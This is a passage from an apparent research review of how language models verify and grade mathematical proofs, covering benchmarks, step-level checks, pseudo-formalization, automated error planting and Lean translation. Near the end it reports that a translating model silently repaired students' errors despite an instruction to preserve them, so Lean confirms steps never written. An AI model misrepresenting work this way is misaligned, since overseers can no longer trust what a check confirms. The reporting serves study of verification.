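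The labels are strict. A step counts as wrong if it contains a mistake, rests on an earlier mistake (an accumulation error), or invokes a result without enough justification. Counting accumulation errors can lower a checker's score on steps but doesn't change the right verdict on the solution. Requiring justification does change verdicts, because a checker that accepts a true but unproved claim has missed an error by this standard.

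Each checker labelled every step of a solution, and the conjunction rule turned the labels into a verdict. Pandit and colleagues report two kinds of average of the pass rate and the detection rate, which let us calculate both rates. The results are consistent with a set of 42 valid solutions and 158 flawed ones.

| Checker | Valid solutions passed | Flawed solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86% | 94% |
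| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 91% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88% | 80% |
| o3 | 90% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 16% |

Like ChatGPT, the weakest checkers failed by marking almost everything correct. Pandit and colleagues found that models better at solving hard problems were generally better checkers, and they suggest that a checker needs some minimum problem-solving ability.

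Some of the difference between checkers comes only from their thresholds for calling a solution flawed. Claude Sonnet 4 caught 21 percentage points fewer flawed solutions than gpt-oss-120B, but it was no worse at telling flawed solutions from valid ones. Its d′, which measures that ability, was about 2.2, compared with about 2.0 for gpt-oss-120B. GPT-4.1 was worse at telling them apart, with a d′ of about 1.1, and was also very lenient. These estimates are rough because there were so few valid solutions.

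GPT-5 did less well at finding the first wrong step in a solution. When it was prompted directly for that step, its balanced accuracy was 71%, compared with 90% for accepting or rejecting the solution. Accuracy rose to 77% when GPT-5 labelled every step and the first one it labelled wrong was taken as its answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained more from labelling every step, rising from 52% to 66%, while GPT-4.1 stayed at 52%. Pandit and colleagues think that having to label each step makes a model inspect it more closely, which helps only if the model can judge whether the step is correct.

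More reasoning before the verdict also helped. The step score of gpt-oss-120B, again a harmonic mean, rose from 61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 75 at its highest. When Pandit and colleagues instead took the majority of up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B, its score barely changed. Ling and colleagues had also gained little from repeated votes on single steps.

One of the errors that a lenient checker missed was in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to a problem from the shortlist for the 2023 International Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini showed that an equation holds at one point, then used it as if it held everywhere. This is like concluding that x² and 2x are the same polynomial because they are equal at x = 2. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from ByteDance, labelled the step correct without mentioning the error.

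The share of errors a checker catches also depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all found errors more easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both caught the smallest share in solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A stronger checker may therefore not catch a much larger share of errors if stronger models also wrote the proofs it reads.

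### Newer models on advanced mathematics

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports how often newer models miss errors in proofs that other models wrote. It also has a stricter measure that counts a rejection only if the checker's analysis is reasonable and points to the error.

| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected with a sound analysis | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
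| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 50.8% | 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 62% of the invalid proofs, and GPT-5.5 rejected almost twice as many invalid proofs as Claude Opus did. The d′ values, calculated here from the first two columns, suggest that the two models were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones. If so, most of GPT-5.5's lead came from a stricter threshold for accepting a proof, which also led it to reject 21% of the valid ones. A more demanding prompt might then help Claude Opus catch many more errors.

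The stricter measure narrows the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. Claude Opus objected less often, but only about one in 13 of its correct rejections lacked a sound analysis of the error, compared with about one in four of GPT-5.5's.

GPT-5.5 is much less biased towards approval than ChatGPT was, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 still have much of that bias. All three models distinguish correct from flawed reasoning better than ChatGPT, which had a d′ of about 0.4 on far easier texts.

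### Twenty-one research-level proofs

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) compared whole-proof checks with a strict step-by-step method on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a challenge built on questions that came up in mathematicians' own research. Experts had judged 11 of the proofs valid and 10 invalid.

The strict method uses an agent, a model that works through a task in many rounds and records its progress in files. The agent splits the proof into single deductions and writes out each one in more detail, listing the earlier statements and outside theorems that the deduction uses. Every outside theorem needs a proof or a precise citation. The agent may call a step flawed only if it can name a false statement or an invalid inference, and it must then recheck its objection. If it makes no progress on the remaining steps in five more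 rounds, it rejects the proof.

The table gives averages over three runs. An invalid proof counted as caught only if the checker also pointed to a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof | 7.3 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex 5.4, strict agent | 8 | 10 |

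When the models checked whole proofs, they caught about 8 of the 10 invalid ones. They also rejected about 3 of the 11 valid ones, a mistake ChatGPT rarely made on whole chains. The agent caught all 10 invalid proofs but failed to verify 3 valid ones.

Those three failures came from conventions that the proofs left unstated. Two divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the problem's definition allows to be zero but specialists assume are positive. The third relies on a property that specialists assume for the groups in question. The agent accepted this third proof when Sun gave it the reference solution and the problem's original conditions. Whether the rejections were mistakes depends on the intended reader, since a newcomer to the field would also need the missing assumptions.

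The agent caught two more invalid proofs than Codex did when Codex read whole proofs, but the comparison includes too few proofs to show that the agent is the better method. Checking one sentence at a time is simpler, and it judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, the same number as the agent. The agent's elaborate rules may therefore have helped little beyond splitting the proof.

Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 proofs correctly with a single request when Sun told it to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" instead of asking whether the proof was correct. Sun suspects that Gemini had seen public discussion of these proofs in training. That is possible, but GPT-5.4 and Codex may have seen it too. Sun discarded runs whose logs mentioned First Proof, which removes cases where a model looked up the answer but not cases where it had learned the answer earlier. The wording of the request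 may also have made Gemini stricter. An experiment on new proofs could separate the two explanations.

According to Sun, the whole-proof checks missed errors because the proofs presented false mathematics from an unfamiliar field in a rigorous style. All three simpler methods accepted one such proof in every run. The agent caught it, possibly because it had to find support for each outside theorem instead of accepting any that sounded right.

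### Rewriting a proof into blocks

Pseudo-formalization gives a proof some of the structure of a formal one while keeping it in ordinary language. The method in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* has four stages:

1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of blocks. Each block states its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them, and names the other blocks whose conclusions it uses. The model can then compare the new version with the original and repair differences.
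2. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the blocks it cites are right.
3. A further request to the model sorts the objections, so that a typing error doesn't sink a proof that is otherwise sound.
4. The process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

For example, an early result in one of the proofs states that a set S cannot contain both a number d and its negative, −d. A later lemma treats this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in S have the same sign. That doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. The claims are far apart in the original text, but the rewritten proof placed the first claim beside the argument that relied on it, and the checker rejected the argument.

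The researchers measured recall, the share of known errors that the checker finds, and precision, the share of its objections that match a known error. Recall resembles the detection rate but counts errors instead of whole proofs. Precision differs from the pass rate because it also depends on how many errors there are to find.

The best-documented test used 16 proofs from First Proof's second round, in which expert referees had described 24 errors. In one run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with pseudo-formalization and 54% when it read whole proofs, a difference of about three errors. Precision was nearly the same, at 77% and 76%, so the gain did not come from objecting more freely. Repeated runs raised recall to 71% with pseudo-formalization but hardly changed it for whole proofs, perhaps because GPT-5.5 kept finding and missing the same errors.

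On the much shorter competition proofs of Hard2Verify, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps with either method after eight runs. Pseudo-formalization's advantage there was mainly the drop in false objections described earlier. The researchers also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a total of 109 errors. Both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight runs, though pseudo-formalization found more. Both also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, though some may be real mistakes that nobody has reported.

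Checking each block separately accounts for only part of the benefit. When the model rewrote the Hard2Verify proofs and then judged the new version in a single request, it still did better than on the original. Stating the premises of each part apparently makes errors easier to see even when the model reads everything at once. Judging each original step separately, without the rewriting, worked less well than the full method.

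### Grading olympiad proofs

A grader who awards points has to judge whether there is an error and how serious it is. For *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues built 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad by planting errors in correct solutions. The errors, such as an unjustified use of a lemma, should lower the score by a chosen number of points out of seven. Two experts then graded each solution.

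The main measure of agreement is weighted kappa. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and it penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. The two experts reached 0.76 with each other. No model reached 0.70 with the experts, even when it had a reference solution and the marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53. Grading this way is harder because the grader has to work out a correct solution itself, but it is the usual situation outside competitions.

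Three of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examined most closely gave too many points. Each model had a reference solution and the marking scheme, and its final grade was the most common of 16. On average, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.4 points too many, Qwen3.5-27B 1.8 and Kimi K2.5 2.2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.6 too few, and its grades agreed best with the experts'.

Making the models less generous did not always make their grading accurate. Ospanov and colleagues had each model write a defence of every possible grade from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judge how fair the defences were and choose the best. Gemini's excess fell to 0.3 points, and its agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63. Kimi's excess fell to 0.2 points, but its agreement rose only from 0.28 to 0.35, because it was still often wrong about particular proofs even though its grades were about right on average.

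Planting errors by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues also automated it with a procedure called TROJAN. Claude Opus 4.6 receives a correct solution, the marking scheme and a target score, and writes a proof with enough errors to earn that score. It then critiques and revises the proof until the errors fit the target. When experts graded 50 of these proofs, 83% of the intended scores were within one point of the experts'. Models graded the automatic proofs slightly more accurately than the handmade ones, so the planted errors were probably a little easier to spot.

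### Training a model to check

Ospanov and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the automatic proofs. When the model had a reference solution, its agreement with the intended grades rose from 0.02 to 0.35, and its average overgrading fell from 3.2 points to 0.3. Without a reference solution, agreement barely changed, from 0.06 to 0.07. The training seems to have taught the model to compare a proof with a correct one and to deduct points, but not to find errors on its own.

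In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to check solutions helps more than training it to solve problems. They trained two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. They rewarded one version for solving mathematics problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were right, with right and wrong solutions in equal numbers. All the models then judged solutions written by a different model.

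| Model | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to check improved all three models, but training to solve did nothing for the smallest and made the middle one worse. This supports Miao and colleagues' suggestion that models check poorly partly because they have had little practice at it. The support is weaker for the largest model, which gained almost as much from learning to solve. This experiment does not show that the difference between the two kinds of training would return in models of frontier size.

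The models trained to check also became about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them, and they wrote shorter solutions. The 7B model used about a quarter as much text.

All the labels came from comparing the final answer with an answer key. A model could therefore earn its reward by solving the problem again without checking the steps, and a chain with faulty reasoning would count as right if it reached the correct answer. The experiment shows that training can make models better at judging answers, but we would need a test with labelled steps to see whether they also get better at judging the reasoning.

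### Errors that no single step contains

A step-by-step check can pass every step of a chain that fails as a whole. Suppose a problem asks for all the numbers whose square is 9, and the chain notes that 3² = 9 and answers 3. Every statement about 3 is true, but no step mentions −3. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this the completeness blind spot, because confirming the proposed solutions doesn't show that there are no others. A checker that sees one step at a time can find the gap only if some step states that there are no other solutions.

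Reading the whole proof makes a missing case visible, but the checker can still miss it. In one Hard2Verify solution, Claude Sonnet 4 had to cover every number that is not an even integer. It covered only numbers whose whole part is odd, which leaves out numbers such as 2.2, and the checker, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step.

A proof can also be sound throughout but establish the wrong statement, as in the chain that misread "pennies". For the First Proof test, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* therefore adds to both methods a separate check that compares the theorem the proof states with the problem as originally posed.

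Some systems combine the two kinds of check for this reason. Lin, Woodruff and colleagues (2026), in *Stellar Colosseum*, describe a Google Research system that writes long proofs in sections. A reviewer checks each section against its assigned task and the sections it depends on. If the section fails, the system rewrites it and leaves the others alone. A second check then covers the original problem and the assembled proof together. It looks for faults that can arise between sections:

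- a section uses an earlier result without meeting its conditions;
- a definition changes meaning along the way;
- the proof omits a case;
- the final conclusion differs from what the problem asked for.

This second check uses several independent reviews and rejects the proof if any reviewer finds a concrete, fatal defect, even if all the others approve it. This rule avoids the weakness of majority voting that Jain and colleagues found.

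Lin and colleagues tested the system on 300 theorems from research papers in theoretical computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 30.3% of them alone and 54.0% within the system. An automatic grader with access to the published proofs graded the attempts. The system also explores many strategies before it writes anything, so the gain doesn't show how much either kind of check contributed.

Another result from the same test does measure checking. Lin and colleagues had a different model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, write eight independent critiques of each finished proof by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The critiques separated right proofs from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.896, even though the proofs had already been through the system's own reviews. Lin and colleagues submitted a proof if Gemini 3.7 Flash judged it correct in at least five critiques. Otherwise, they submitted a proof that the system had written with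 Gemini 3.7 Flash. This raised the share of theorems proved to 71.0%, compared with 64.7% when they chose by Gemini 3.1 Pro's own internal check. The difference fits the earlier evidence that a second model can catch errors the writer's own check misses.

### Formal proof checkers

Lean, a programming language in which proofs are written as code, avoids the problem of a lenient reader. A small program called the kernel uses fixed rules to check whether every inference follows. It has no threshold to set, and it checks a long proof as strictly as a short one. Researchers already use Lean for new results, including ten advances in mathematics and computer science that, according to Lin and colleagues, OpenAI published with Lean certificates.

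Someone still has to translate the problem into Lean, and the kernel checks only the translation. Suppose a theorem states that the smallest whole number with a certain property is less than 10. By convention, Lean's standard function for the smallest element of a set of whole numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. If no number has the property, the translated theorem becomes "0 is less than 10", and Lean accepts a proof of it even though the original statement assumes that such a number exists. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a proof that succeeds because of this convention.

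A translation can also go wrong by leaving out a condition. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (for real numbers, a closed and bounded set) attains its maximum. The empty set is compact but has no points, so the Lean version must also require the set to be nonempty. Without that condition, the statement is false and can't be proved, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19% of a leading system's translations changed the meaning in some way.

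Translation errors are more common in incorrect steps, which are the ones a checker needs to catch. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts found that the system misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 of those 22 steps, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, which made the multiplication impossible. Lean could not process the statement, so the translating model kept revising it until Lean could. These revisions repaired the student's error, despite an instruction to preserve what the student meant, so Lean can then confirm a step that the student never wrote.

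Automatic tools can find some bad translations, for example by searching for a counterexample to the formal statement. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), finding many other defects still requires understanding what the statement should mean. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for evaluating proofs with evidence from Lean, uses a language model for this. The model is given one step and its Lean version, and scores whether the objects, the direction of the implication and the roles of assumptions and conclusions match. Lean's kernel checks the formal step exactly, but how much that result tells us about the original proof depends on how accurately the model scores the match.
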